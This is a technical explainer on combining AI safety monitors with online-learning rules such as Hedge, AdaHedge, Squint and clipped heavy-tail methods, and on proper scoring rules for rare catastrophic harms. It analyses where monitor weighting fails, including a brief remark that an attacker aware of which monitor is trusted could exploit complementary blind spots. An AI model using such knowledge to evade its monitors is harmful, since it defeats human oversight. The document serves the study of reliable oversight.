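Properness matters most when advisors adapt to the score, for instance when their developers train on it. It also helps with advisors that never change, since one that states the true probabilities will beat the others in the long run under any strictly proper score. But all real advisors are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

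In the running example, an advisor that always states 0.5%, five times the true rate, gets a worse Brier score than one that always states one in a million, a thousand times too low (0.001015 against 0.001000, where lower is better). The logarithmic score reverses the ranking, with 0.0103 for the first advisor and 0.0138 for the second. An overseer worried about catastrophes would surely choose the logarithmic score.

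The Brier score is weak here because it squares differences that are already small. If Hedge used it with $\eta = 1$, the Watchful advisor would have only about 1.4 times the Silent advisor's weight after 10,000 actions, and would need roughly 150,000 actions to reach 100 times. The Watchful advisor also needs about four catches to offset the loss from 200 false alarms. If bad luck left it with only three, the Silent advisor would come out ahead.

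An overseer could try to magnify the gap by reporting how much each score improves on that of a reference forecast, such as always stating the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that such rescaled scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper. For the Brier score, this problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, but even the rescaled figure for the Watchful advisor is only 3%.

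### The logarithmic score turns Hedge into Bayesian updating

Let $p_i$ be the probability that advisor $i$ gave to what actually happened. Its logarithmic loss is $-\ln p_i$. With $\eta = 1$, Hedge multiplies its weight by $e^{\ln p_i}$, which is just $p_i$:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}$$

This is Bayes' rule. The old weight is the prior probability that advisor $i$'s probabilities are the correct ones, $p_i$ is the likelihood of the outcome if they are, and the new weight is the posterior.

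The regret guarantee becomes very simple. Suppose the overseer announces the weighted average of the advisors' probabilities (there are other ways to combine them), and its own loss is the logarithmic loss of that average. The probability it gave to the outcome is then $\sum_j w_j p_j$. That is also the factor by which the total raw weight, before rescaling, shrinks in this round. So after $T$ rounds the total raw weight equals the product of all the probabilities that the overseer gave to the outcomes. The total can't be smaller than the best advisor's part of it, which is $1/K$ times the product of that advisor's probabilities. Taking minus the logarithm of both gives

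$$\text{overseer's total loss} \;\le\; \text{best advisor's total loss} + \ln K$$

With ten advisors, the regret is at most $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, regardless of the number of rounds. This bound has the same form as the $\ln 8$ limit in the football test. The proof doesn't require losses to lie between 0 and 1, so the bound holds even if some advisor's loss is infinite.

The Silent advisor gets an infinite loss at the first harmful action because it had said harm was impossible, and its weight drops to zero permanently. Hedge eliminates an advisor only in this case. Gneiting and Raftery's definition of a well-behaved score explicitly allows an infinite penalty for a stated probability of 0.

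Eliminating an advisor for missing an event to which it gave zero probability seems harsh but fair if its actual estimate is zero, but it is unfair if the estimate was rounded down. If the overseer records probabilities to three decimal places, the Watchful advisor's 0.02% becomes 0, and its first miss would eliminate it. A floor of one in a million under all stated probabilities would prevent this and cap the loss in any round at about 13.8.

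A more sensible rival for the Watchful advisor always states the base rate of harm, 0.1%, without distinguishing one action from another. Its average logarithmic loss is 0.0079, against 0.0053 for the Watchful advisor, a difference of about 0.0026 nats per action (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Starting from equal weights, the Watchful advisor needs a lead of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats to reach 100-to-1 odds, which takes about 1,800 actions on average.

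The average hides how uneven the process is:

| What happens | Effect on the odds in favour of the Watchful advisor |
|---|---|
| It flags a harmful action | multiplied by 38.5 |
| It misses a harmful action | multiplied by 0.20 |
| It flags a harmless action | multiplied by 0.96 |
| It passes a harmless action | multiplied by 1.0008 |

Two catches are enough to raise the odds above 100 to 1, and nearly all the learning comes from the rare harmful actions. Each false alarm lowers the odds a little and each correct pass raises them a little, and over 1,000 harmless actions these changes almost cancel out. So false alarms no longer steadily reduce the Watchful advisor's standing, as they did when each one deducted a full point.

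The Watchful advisor does lose ground to a Silent advisor that states one in a million instead of 0, and after 1,000 harmless actions it has about 37% of the Silent advisor's weight. This is reasonable, because a quiet period is more likely if harm is nearly impossible. The first harmful action more than reverses the loss. A catch multiplies the Watchful advisor's odds by about 38,000, and even a miss multiplies them by about 200, because its stated 0.02% was much closer to the truth than one in a million.

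The logarithmic score ignores how much damage an action does, so the overseer has to account for damage when it decides, by blocking any action whose probability of harm is above 1 in 1,001. Low regret in nats therefore doesn't ensure low regret in damage. Suppose the best advisor gives a harmful action a 0.11% probability of harm and the overseer's average is 0.09%. The overseer loses only 0.2 nats more than that advisor, but its estimate is below the threshold, so it allows the action and incurs damage of 1,000.

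### Judging advisors only when disaster strikes

After an incident, people tend to ask which advisors predicted it. On the ten harmful actions alone, the Watchful advisor is right eight times, while an advisor that flags everything is right all ten times.

If people only check forecasts after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. They cite the attention economists received for predicting the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the trial of Italian scientists who had not warned the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

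Their simulation shows that the problem affects good forecasters as well as unlucky ones. They draw 10,000 numbers, each the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know and a larger part that nobody can. The "perfect" forecaster states the knowable part. The "unconditional" forecaster always states the overall average. The "extremist" adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast, which is a huge error on this scale.

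| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. This reversal disappears when enough of the outcome can be known in advance, so the dilemma is most serious for events that are hard to predict.

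Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can mislead in real data too. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. The model that did best over all quarters did worse than a simpler one when the researchers scored only the most extreme tenth of quarters. On those quarters, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

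An overseer might hope for a compromise that keeps every action in the record but multiplies the score by 1,000 whenever the action was harmful. Lerch and colleagues explain why this fails as well. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, and the advisor now does best by stating

$$q = \frac{1000\,p}{1000\,p + (1-p)}$$

An advisor that believes the probability is 3.85% should state 97.6%, and one that believes it is 0.02% should state 17%. An overseer that knew every advisor was doing this could convert the stated numbers back to the advisors' beliefs. But if only some advisors adapt, those that still report their true beliefs lose weight.

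An overseer can fix this by scoring every action, including the uneventful ones. It can still study subsets if it selects them by the advisor's forecast rather than by the outcome. For example, it can take all the actions to which an advisor gave about a 4% chance of harm and check whether about 4% of them were harmful.

### Can a good average score vouch for the worst cases?

An advisor could also forecast how much damage an action will do. The worst outcomes may be thousands of times worse than typical ones, so the overseer cares most about the *tail* of the forecast, meaning the probabilities the advisor gives to extreme damage.

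Statisticians have built proper scores that emphasise the tail. One of them, the censored likelihood score, can use the forecast's full distribution above a chosen damage level but only its total probability below that level. Lerch and colleagues found that such scores restored the correct ranking in their simulation but were often no better than the ordinary logarithmic score at telling a good forecast from a bad one. The Neyman-Pearson lemma helps explain the second finding. When one of two forecasts is true, the most powerful test between them compares the likelihoods they gave to all the data, which is what the difference in their logarithmic scores does.

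Tail-weighted scores can bring back the original problem. If no damage in the record exceeds the chosen level, the best score goes to the advisor whose forecast gave the least probability to exceeding it, even if that advisor called extreme damage nearly impossible. Lerch and colleagues simulated this with samples of 100 from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the level, the tests increasingly favoured a light-tailed forecast over a better one with a heavier tail.

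Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved a more general limit. Let $G$ be the true distribution of damage and $F$ one with a much heavier tail. Build a forecast that follows $F$ with a small probability $\lambda$ and $G$ otherwise. However small $\lambda$ is, extreme damage under this forecast is eventually far more likely than under $G$. Yet for every proper score, its expected score exceeds the best possible one by at most

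$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\bigl[S(G,F) - S(F,F)\bigr]$$

where $S(A,B)$ is the expected score of forecast $A$ when $B$ is true. This shrinks to zero with $\lambda$, so two forecasts can have almost the same expected score and completely different tails.

The forecast here exaggerates the danger. Similar algebra covers the more worrying case, where the forecast omits a real danger. If one action in a million is of a far more destructive kind, an advisor that leaves this kind out loses, per action, at most a millionth of the bracketed difference, as long as that difference is finite.

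Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores at once doesn't help. They propose checking the tail directly. An overseer would choose a high damage level, compare how often damage exceeds it with the predicted frequency, and then compare the sizes of the excesses with the predicted sizes. They tried this on European rainfall, where heavy rain is frequent enough for these comparisons, but an overseer with ten harmful actions on record has very little data to check.

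The theorem concerns only the extreme end of the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that practical decisions often depend on less extreme quantities, such as the level of damage that only 1 action in 100 exceeds, and proper scores can assess forecasts of these. But they add that scores may vary so much from case to case that realistic samples are too small to compare forecasters. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which applies proper scores to recent machine learning models, lists the same two limitations: close average scores don't imply similar tails, and rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

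## How fast should weights change after an error?

A miss adds 1,000 to an advisor's loss and a false alarm adds 1, so the Watchful advisor's total loss is far below the Silent advisor's. The learning rate $\eta$ determines how strongly Hedge responds to that difference. At $\eta = 0$ the weights never change. As $\eta$ grows without limit, Hedge becomes *Follow-the-Leader*, a rule that puts all the weight on whichever advisor has the lowest total loss so far.

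### The best rate for the worst case

Suppose every loss lies between 0 and $B$. de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, derive Hedge's guarantee by comparing the overseer's loss in each round with a slightly smaller number, the *mix loss*:

$$m_t = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \sum_i w_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}$$

The sum inside the logarithm is the fraction of the total raw weight (the weight before any rescaling) that survives round $t$. Write $M$ for the sum of the mix losses over all $T$ rounds. The raw weights then end with a total of $e^{-\eta M}$. As in the earlier proof, this can't be smaller than the best advisor's part, $e^{-\eta L^*}/K$, so

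$$M \le L^* + \frac{\ln K}{\eta}$$

Theorists call the total raw weight a *potential*, and this step a potential argument. What remains is the gap between the mix loss and the overseer's real loss, which is the plain weighted average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about bounded random quantities, limits the gap to $\eta B^2/8$ per round. Adding $T$ of these gaps gives

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\,T B^2}{8}$$

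A small $\eta$ makes the first term large, because the overseer is slow to find the best advisor. A large $\eta$ makes the second term large, because the overseer overreacts to single rounds. The two terms are equal at

$$\eta = \frac{1}{B}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln K}{T}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad R_T \le B\sqrt{\frac{T \ln K}{2}}$$

For ten advisors, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, this upper limit is 107, about half of Freund and Schapire's 217. According to de Rooij and colleagues, it matches the known lower limit for the worst possible sequence of losses.

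In the running example $B$ is 1,000, so the bound is about 107,000. The Silent advisor loses only 10,000, and even an overseer that missed every harmful action and flagged every harmless one would lose only 19,990, so the bound guarantees nothing. It is so loose because it has to cover a sequence in which a catastrophe is possible in every round. It includes $\eta B^2/8$ for each of the 10,000 actions, although on 9,990 of them nobody can lose more than 1.

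The matching learning rate is about 0.000043, which is far too low. At that rate, missing a harmful action cuts an advisor's weight by only about 4%. After all ten harmful actions, the Silent advisor still has 72% as much weight as the Watchful one.

### A rate that reacts too fast

At $\eta = 0.1$, the opposite problems arise. After 1,000 quiet actions, the Watchful advisor's weight has fallen to 14% of the Silent advisor's, as before. If these are the only two advisors, the overseer has an 88% chance of following the Silent one when the first harmful action arrives.

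A miss at this rate multiplies an advisor's weight by $e^{-100}$, which reduces it almost to zero. This seems fine for the Silent advisor, but the Watchful advisor misses 20% of harmful actions, and another advisor may catch one of those by luck. Suppose the other eight advisors flag 10% of all actions at random. There is then an 11% chance that the Watchful advisor misses the first harmful action while at least one of the random flaggers catches it. If that happens after 1,000 actions, the lucky advisor has a total loss of about 100 and the Watchful advisor about 1,020. The Watchful advisor's weight is then $e^{-92}$ times the lucky advisor's, so the overseer follows an advisor that flags at random.

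The mistake is temporary because Hedge's weights depend only on total losses, so the Watchful advisor recovers its weight as soon as it catches a harmful action that the lucky one misses. One stroke of bad luck leads to roughly one extra missed harmful action. A lead that changes repeatedly is more dangerous. De Rooij and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, Follow-the-Leader's regret is at most the number of times the lead changes. With losses up to 1,000, each change can add 1,000 to the regret.

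In one constructed sequence, two advisors take turns erring, and the one in the lead is always the next to err. After 1,000 rounds each advisor has lost about 500, while Follow-the-Leader, which always trusts the advisor in the lead, has lost about 1,000. An attacker who knew which of two monitors the overseer currently trusted could produce something similar if the monitors had complementary blind spots.

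### Bounds that shrink when the best advisor does well

The worst-case bound grows with the number of rounds even if almost nothing happens in them. A *small-loss bound* depends on the best advisor's total loss instead. *Adaptive Hedge* (2011) gives one for losses between 0 and 1. Rescaled to losses between 0 and $B$, the learning rate and the bound are

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{L^* B}}, \qquad R_T \le \sqrt{2L^*B\ln K} + B\ln K$$

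If the Watchful advisor is the best of the ten, $L^*$ is 2,200 and the bound is about 5,500. The overseer's total loss is then at most about 7,700, which is less than the loss from following the Silent advisor (10,000) or blocking everything (9,990). This is the first guarantee for the running example that would justify using Hedge. The guarantee also doesn't include $T$, so another million uneventful actions would leave it unchanged if they added nothing to $L^*$.

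The term $B \ln K$, about 2,300 here, remains even if one advisor is perfect. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because the overseer has to find out which one is perfect. Brânzei and Peres show that when all mistakes count equally and one of ten advisors is perfect, even the optimal rule makes an average of about 1.6 mistakes on the worst sequence.

The small-loss rate for the running example is about 0.00145. We can compare it with the other two rates in a simpler version that has only the Silent and Watchful advisors. Every thousandth action is harmful. The Watchful advisor raises 20 false alarms before each harmful action, and it misses the fourth and eighth harmful actions. Its total loss is still 2,200.

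| Learning rate | Raw weight left after one miss | Raw weight left after 20 false alarms | Overseer's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000043 | 96% | 99.9% | about 5,800 |
| 0.00145 | 24% | 97% | about 3,000 |
| 0.1 | practically none | 14% | about 3,100 |

The fast rate does almost as well as the middle rate here because the lead never changes again after the first harmful action. But the fast rate has no useful guarantee for runs where the lead changes again later.

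The overseer needs $L^*$ to calculate the small-loss rate, but $L^*$ is known only at the end. The overseer could guess it. With the right value, the full inequality behind the bound limits the overseer's total loss to about 7,200 (the simpler formula above gives a looser limit of 7,700). A guess ten times too high raises the limit to about 9,000, and a guess ten times too low raises it to about 12,500. So it is better to overestimate the best advisor's loss than to underestimate it.

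### Letting the losses set the rate

The oldest way to avoid guessing is the *doubling trick*. The overseer picks a limit for the unknown quantity, runs Hedge with the rate that suits that limit, and restarts with double the limit whenever the quantity exceeds it. *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, 2007) describes versions for an unknown number of rounds, an unknown loss range and an unknown best loss. Doubling generally worsens the regret bound by only a constant factor, plus a logarithmic term when the best loss is unknown. But each restart resets all advisors to equal weights, which discards what the overseer had learned about them.

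A smoother option is to lower the rate a little every round. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which combines economic forecasts, includes a version with $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln K/t}$ for losses between 0 and 1. This avoids restarts, but the rate falls each round regardless of the errors observed. In the running example, a miss would cut a weight by about 9% at action 1,000 but by only 3% at action 10,000, even if no errors had occurred in between.

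Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues looked for bounds that depend on the actual losses. They call a bound *zero-order* if it uses only the number of rounds and the largest possible loss, *first-order* if it uses a sum of losses, and *second-order* if it uses a sum of squares. Squares help because the $TB^2$ in the worst-case bound can be replaced by the sum of each round's squared gap between the worst and the best advisor's loss. In the running example, this sum is about 10 million instead of 10 billion, because only ten rounds have a gap of up to 1,000. The best fixed rate for this sum limits the regret to about 3,400.

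Their main rule for Hedge uses the variance of the advisors' losses in each round, weighted by the current weights. Let $V$ be the sum of these variances so far, and let $E$ be the largest gap between two advisors in any round so far, rounded up to a power of 2. The rule sets

$$\eta = \min\left\{\frac{1}{E},\; 1.07\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{V}}\right\}$$

and guarantees a regret of at most $4\sqrt{V\ln K} + 4B\ln K + 6B$, where $B$ now stands for the largest gap between two advisors in any round. The variance is small when the advisors agree, and also when nearly all the weight is on one of them. An overseer that has settled on a good advisor therefore stops adding to its regret bound.

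de Rooij and colleagues refined this into *AdaHedge*. The derivation of the worst-case rate balanced $\ln K/\eta$ against an upper limit on the total gap between the overseer's loss and the mix loss. But the overseer can simply measure that gap as it goes along. If $\Delta$ is the total so far, AdaHedge sets

$$\eta = \frac{\ln K}{\Delta}$$

The rate starts at infinity, so AdaHedge begins as Follow-the-Leader, and it falls as the gap accumulates. After each round, AdaHedge recalculates all the weights from the advisors' total losses with the new rate. Its regret is at most

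$$2\sqrt{V\ln K} + B\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\ln K + 2\right)$$

AdaHedge needs no information in advance, not even the size of the largest loss. Multiplying every loss by 1,000 would not change its weights.

Because $\Delta$ never shrinks, the rate never rises. De Rooij and colleagues warn of a "nasty feedback loop" in which a few difficult early rounds lower the rate, the lower rate spreads the weights more evenly, and the gap then grows faster, lowering the rate further. They demonstrate this with a variant of their alternating sequence, in which the same advisor errs in both of the first two rounds before the two start taking turns. The lead never changes after the first round, so Follow-the-Leader's regret is only 1/2, but AdaHedge's keeps growing. Their remedy, FlipFlop, switches between the two rules and keeps its regret within a constant factor of both Follow-the-Leader's regret and AdaHedge's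 guarantee.

*Squint* doesn't choose a rate at all. Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*, average over all the rates between 0 and 1/2, for losses between 0 and 1. With equal starting weights, advisor $i$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\int_0^{1/2} e^{\eta R_i - \eta^2 V_i}\,d\eta$$

Here $R_i$ is the overseer's total loss minus advisor $i$'s, and $V_i$ is the sum of the squared differences between their losses in each round. An advisor gains weight by doing better than the overseer, and gains more if it does so steadily. Unlike AdaHedge, Squint keeps a separate $V_i$ for each advisor. Its guarantee also improves when several advisors are good, since the overseer then needs less evidence to find one of them.

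In the running example, the Silent advisor loses 7,800 more than the Watchful one, so these guarantees are useful only if they limit regret to less than 7,800.

| Rule | What the overseer must know in advance | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, worst-case rate | number of rounds, largest loss | 107,000 |
| Hedge, small-loss rate | largest loss, best advisor's total | 5,500 |
| Hedge, rate based on squared gaps | sum of squared gaps | 3,400 |
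| Variance rule of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | nothing | 25,000 |
| AdaHedge | nothing | 9,900 |
| Squint | largest loss | 44,000 |

Only the two rates that require hindsight meet the standard. The other second-order rules fail mainly because their bounds include a few multiples of the largest single loss. With ten harmful actions, this term makes up more than half of each of the last three limits. Theorists usually treat it as negligible, which it is over millions of eventful rounds.

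In practice, the rules can do much better than these limits. In the two-advisor run above, AdaHedge loses about 4,000 in total, for a regret of about 1,800.

Recent work has refined the bounds but has not removed this difficulty. A note by Orabona (2026) eliminates a term in Squint's bound that is only about 2.2 for 10,000 rounds. *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm* (2026) replaces the separate $V_i$ with one shared by all advisors, which can make the bound better or worse. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, prove a similar bound for a rule with no learning rate to set, but the bound's constants are so large that the limit for the running example would be about 490,000.

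### After one huge loss

In AdaHedge's run with the Silent and Watchful advisors, a single catastrophe sharply lowers the learning rate. During the first 1,000 actions, no loss exceeds 1. The rate settles at about 1.1, and 20 false alarms reduce the Watchful advisor's share of the weight to about 3 in 10 billion. When the first harmful action arrives, the overseer follows the Silent advisor and loses 1,000. The gap $\Delta$ jumps from 0.6 to about 980, so the rate falls to about 0.0007.

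This helps at first. AdaHedge recalculates the weights from total losses, and at the new rate the 20 old false alarms barely affect them. The Watchful advisor's share jumps to two thirds.

But from then on, ordinary errors have almost no effect on the weights. Halving an advisor's weight now takes about 980 extra false alarms, whereas before the catastrophe one was more than enough. Suppose two advisors catch the same harmful actions, but one flags 2% of harmless actions and the other flags 20%. At the earlier rate, the overseer would clearly prefer the first within a few actions. At the new rate, it takes about 5,400 actions for the second advisor's weight to fall to half the first's.

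The variance rule behaves similarly. A gap of 1,000 raises $E$ to 1,024, so the rate can never again be above 1/1,024. $E$ records the gap between any two advisors, whatever their weights, so one useless advisor with almost no weight can slow down learning about all the others. AdaHedge avoids this because an error by an advisor with almost no weight adds almost nothing to $\Delta$.

Squint requires the largest possible loss in advance. If this is set to 1,000, Squint uses only learning rates up to 1/2,000 from the start. These low rates protect the Watchful advisor during a quiet period, so after 20 false alarms it still has 99.5% as much weight as the Silent advisor. But the same low rates also make Squint slow to learn. Even after the Silent advisor misses the first harmful action and the Watchful advisor catches it, the Watchful advisor has only 56% of the weight.

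Mhammedi, Koolen and van Erven (2019) explain in *Lipschitz Adaptivity with Multiple Learning Rates in Online Learning* that overstating the largest loss by some factor is like having that many times less data, and that understating it is worse because the method can then fail completely. An overseer that entered a million as the largest loss to be safe would need about a thousand times as many actions to learn as much.

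One version of Squint finds the range of losses by itself. It restarts whenever the largest difference between the overseer's loss and an advisor's has grown too much since the last restart. Its designers expect such jumps to be rare after the first few rounds, which is reasonable for most data but not for rare catastrophes. In the two-advisor run, the first harmful action would trigger a restart. The Silent advisor would miss that action, but both advisors would begin the next round with equal weights, so the overseer would lose what it learned from one of only ten informative events.

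If a miss does 1,000 times as much damage as a false alarm, an overseer can perhaps accept a low rate, because weak reactions to false alarms matter little. The problem is worse if one action does far more damage than the rest. After a single loss of a million, the variance rule's rate can't exceed about one in a million. A later miss with a loss of 1,000 would then cut an advisor's weight by only 0.1%, so the overseer would react to an ordinary catastrophe about as weakly as it had reacted to a false alarm.

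One response is to limit how much any single loss can change the weights. Moulin and colleagues credit Orseau and Hutter with observing that an algorithm may never recover from an update that is too extreme, so it is sometimes better to ignore a loss. In 2019, Mhammedi and colleagues left open the general question of when it is possible to learn well if very large losses are very rare.

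## What can be guaranteed when a single loss may outweigh all the others?

The guarantees for Hedge and its relatives mostly depend on the largest possible loss, $B$. If a single action could do almost unlimited damage, an overseer has no useful figure for $B$. Theorists then put a limit on an average instead. They assume that, for some $\epsilon$ above 0 and at most 1, every advisor's loss in every round satisfies

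$$\mathbb{E}\left[|\ell|^{1+\epsilon}\right] \le \theta$$

The average is over what could happen next, given everything that has happened so far. An adversary can still change the odds every round, but any huge losses it makes possible must be rare. Losses that satisfy this condition and have no useful upper limit are *heavy-tailed*.

At $\epsilon = 1$ the condition limits the average squared loss. The Silent advisor loses 1,000 on 1 action in 1,000, so its average squared loss is $0.001 \times 1000^2 = 1{,}000$. No advisor in the running example can have a noticeably higher average, so $\theta = 1{,}000$ covers all ten.

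Adding a far worse kind of action, which occurs once in a million and does damage of a million, raises the Silent advisor's average squared loss to about a million. At $\epsilon = 1/2$, where the condition uses the power 1.5 instead of 2, the average rises only from about 32 to about 1,030. A smaller $\epsilon$ therefore allows for heavier tails but gives a weaker guarantee.

### The term that was supposed to be small

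Bounds for algorithms such as AdaHedge include a term that depends on the largest loss, which theorists call "lower-order". Moulin and colleagues show that when losses are heavy-tailed, this term can outgrow the main term, which grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

In their example, each of $K$ advisors has a loss of $\sqrt{KT}$ with probability $1/(KT)$ in each of $T$ rounds, and no loss otherwise. The average squared loss is exactly 1. But on average one large loss occurs during the run, and the expected largest loss is about $0.63\sqrt{KT}$. For ten advisors and 10,000 rounds, that is about 200, while $\sqrt{\theta T \ln K}$, the main term without its constant, is about 152. For a thousand advisors and the same number of rounds, the figures are about 2,000 and 263.

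A better proof probably wouldn't remove the extra term. Moulin and colleagues sketch an argument that applies to rules that keep the learning rate below 1 divided by the largest loss, as most of the older ones do. They consider a case where one advisor is perfect and all the others lose at least 1 in every round. At such a low learning rate, an overseer needs a number of rounds proportional to the largest loss to move most of its trust to the perfect advisor. In the sketch, its regret is at least 0.29 times the expected largest loss.

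In 2019, Ashok Cutkosky introduced a method for handling losses of unknown size. It shrinks each round's losses so that none exceeds the largest seen in earlier rounds. The amounts removed add up to at most the largest loss of the whole run. That total is small when losses are bounded, but here a single loss may outweigh all the others, so the method brings the largest-loss term back into the guarantee.

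Moulin and colleagues instead give each advisor its own learning rate and ignore some losses completely. Call the overseer's loss minus an advisor's loss that advisor's *gap* for the round. If the gap $r$ is larger in size than $1/\eta$, the rule leaves it out of the update. This kind of *clipping* costs little on average, because any gap that large satisfies

$$|r| \le \eta\, r^2$$

and the condition on the losses limits the average of $r^2$. The resulting regret grows like $\sqrt{\theta T \log K}$, and the overseer needs to know neither $\theta$ nor the largest loss.

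This greatly improves how the bound grows, but it doesn't help much in the running example. Ignoring constants, the bound is $\sqrt{\theta T \ln K}$, or about 4,800. With the constants that Shibukawa and Ito give for one of these algorithms, it is about 111,000, compared with 9,900 for AdaHedge. That bound would guarantee that the overseer does better than the Silent advisor only after about two million actions. The new rules are useful when there are many advisors or the largest loss is far above 1,000.

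### Finding the one perfect advisor

Shibukawa and Ito use a simple case to work out how well any rule could do. One advisor never errs, but the overseer doesn't know which. Each of the others errs independently in each round with probability $q$, and each error causes a loss of $B$.

Only errors help the overseer here. An error proves that an advisor is not the perfect one, while a round without errors leaves all the advisors with clean records looking equally good. If $q$ is 1 in 1,000, a flawed advisor has a 37% chance of a clean record after 1,000 rounds, so about three of the nine flawed advisors still look perfect. With $m$ flawed advisors left, the next error takes about $1/(mq)$ rounds to arrive. Exposing all nine therefore takes about

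$$\frac{1}{q}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac19\right) \approx 2{,}830 \text{ rounds}$$

This sum grows like $(\log K)/q$. Doubling the number of advisors adds only about 700 rounds, but halving the error rate doubles the time.

The sensible rule is to drop each advisor at its first error and divide the weight equally among the rest. When $n$ advisors remain, each has a weight of $1/n$, so the next error costs the overseer $B/n$. The first error costs $B/10$ and the last $B/2$. If no two errors fall in the same round, the total is

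$$B\left(\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1K\right)$$

which is about 1,930 for ten advisors and $B = 1{,}000$. Simultaneous errors can only reduce it. No other rule does better on average over which advisor is the perfect one, because nothing distinguishes the advisors with clean records and every way of dividing the weight among them has the same expected loss.

Shibukawa and Ito prove a limit of $B(\ln K)/128$ for this case, or about 18. It is more than a hundred times smaller because they wanted to show how regret must grow, and their proof loses constant factors. Both figures grow in proportion to $B \log K$ when there are many advisors.

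The running example is easier in one respect, because a single harmful action tests all ten advisors at once. If the nine flawed advisors all missed the same harmful action, an overseer with equal weights would lose 900 and know immediately which advisor was perfect.

The same case yields the general limit. A flawed advisor's average of $|\ell|^{1+\epsilon}$ is $qB^{1+\epsilon}$, so for a given $\theta$ an adversary can make errors costlier only by making them rarer. Its best choice is to make them so rare that the overseer needs the whole run to find the perfect advisor, which means $q = (\log K)/T$. Then $B = (\theta T/\log K)^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$, and the cost of about $B \log K$ becomes

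$$(\theta T)^{\frac{1}{1+\epsilon}}\,(\log K)^{\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}}$$

Shibukawa and Ito prove that no rule can guarantee slower growth in regret than this, and that their rule achieves this rate even without knowing $\epsilon$ or $\theta$. At $\epsilon = 1$, the rate is the $\sqrt{\theta T\log K}$ of Moulin and colleagues. As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, it becomes proportional to $T$, so the overseer may never learn enough to reduce its average regret.

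### What clipping does to one miss

Shibukawa and Ito's simplest rule does need $\epsilon$ and $\theta$. In round $t$ it works like this:

1. Calculate a threshold, $\beta_t = \left(\dfrac{\theta t}{1+\ln K}\right)^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$.
2. Give each advisor a weight proportional to $e^{-L_i/\beta_t}$, where $L_i$ is its running total. This is Hedge with a learning rate of $1/\beta_t$.
3. When the losses come in, calculate each advisor's gap $r_i$, the overseer's loss minus the advisor's.
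4. If $|r_i|$ is at most $\beta_t$, subtract $r_i$ from $L_i$. Otherwise leave $L_i$ unchanged.

Take $\epsilon = 1$, $\theta = 1{,}000$ and ten advisors. At round 1,000 the threshold is about 550. Suppose an advisor with 10% of the weight misses a harmful action that all the others catch. The overseer loses 100. The advisor that missed has a gap of $100 - 1{,}000 = -900$, which is beyond the threshold, so the rule drops it. The others have gaps of $+100$, which count. Their totals fall by 100, and the weight of the advisor that missed, relative to each of theirs, is multiplied by

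$$e^{-100/550} \approx 0.83$$

The relative weight therefore falls by about 17%. Without clipping, the difference between the totals would be the full 1,000, and the relative weight would fall by about 84%. The advisor's share of all the weight falls from 10% to 8.5% with clipping and would fall to 1.8% without it.

A larger loss can even have a smaller effect. The next table keeps everything the same except the size of the loss:

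| Loss of the one advisor that errs | Fall in its relative weight, with clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 17% |
| 600 | 66% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | none | practically all |
| 1,000,000 | none | practically all |

A loss of 1,000 changes the weights no more than a loss of 100. When the loss exceeds about 5,500, the other advisors' gaps also exceed the threshold, so the rule learns nothing from the round.

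Clipping can also cancel the credit for a correct warning. Suppose nine advisors with 90% of the weight miss a harmful action and the tenth catches it. The overseer loses 900, so the tenth advisor has a gap of $+900$, which the rule drops. The other nine have gaps of only $-100$ because the overseer mostly followed them. The tenth advisor's weight rises from 10% to about 12%, compared with 41% without clipping.

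The threshold grows over time, so the rule eventually stops clipping losses of a given size. In the running example, the threshold passes 1,000 at about round 3,300, by which time about three harmful actions have occurred. The same pattern holds for every $\epsilon$. If errors of size $B$ are as frequent as $\theta$ allows, with probability $q = \theta/B^{1+\epsilon}$, the threshold reaches $B$ after $(1+\ln K)/q$ rounds. With ten advisors, an advisor making such errors would have made about 3.3 of them on average by then. Until that point, the rule clips these losses as possible noise.

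### Why the guarantee still holds

Clipping changes what the overseer learns from a loss, but the regret still includes the whole loss. The proof has to show that the dropped parts are small on average. The rule only drops a gap that is larger than $\beta_t$, and any such gap satisfies

$$|r| \le \frac{|r|^{1+\epsilon}}{\beta_t^{\,\epsilon}}$$

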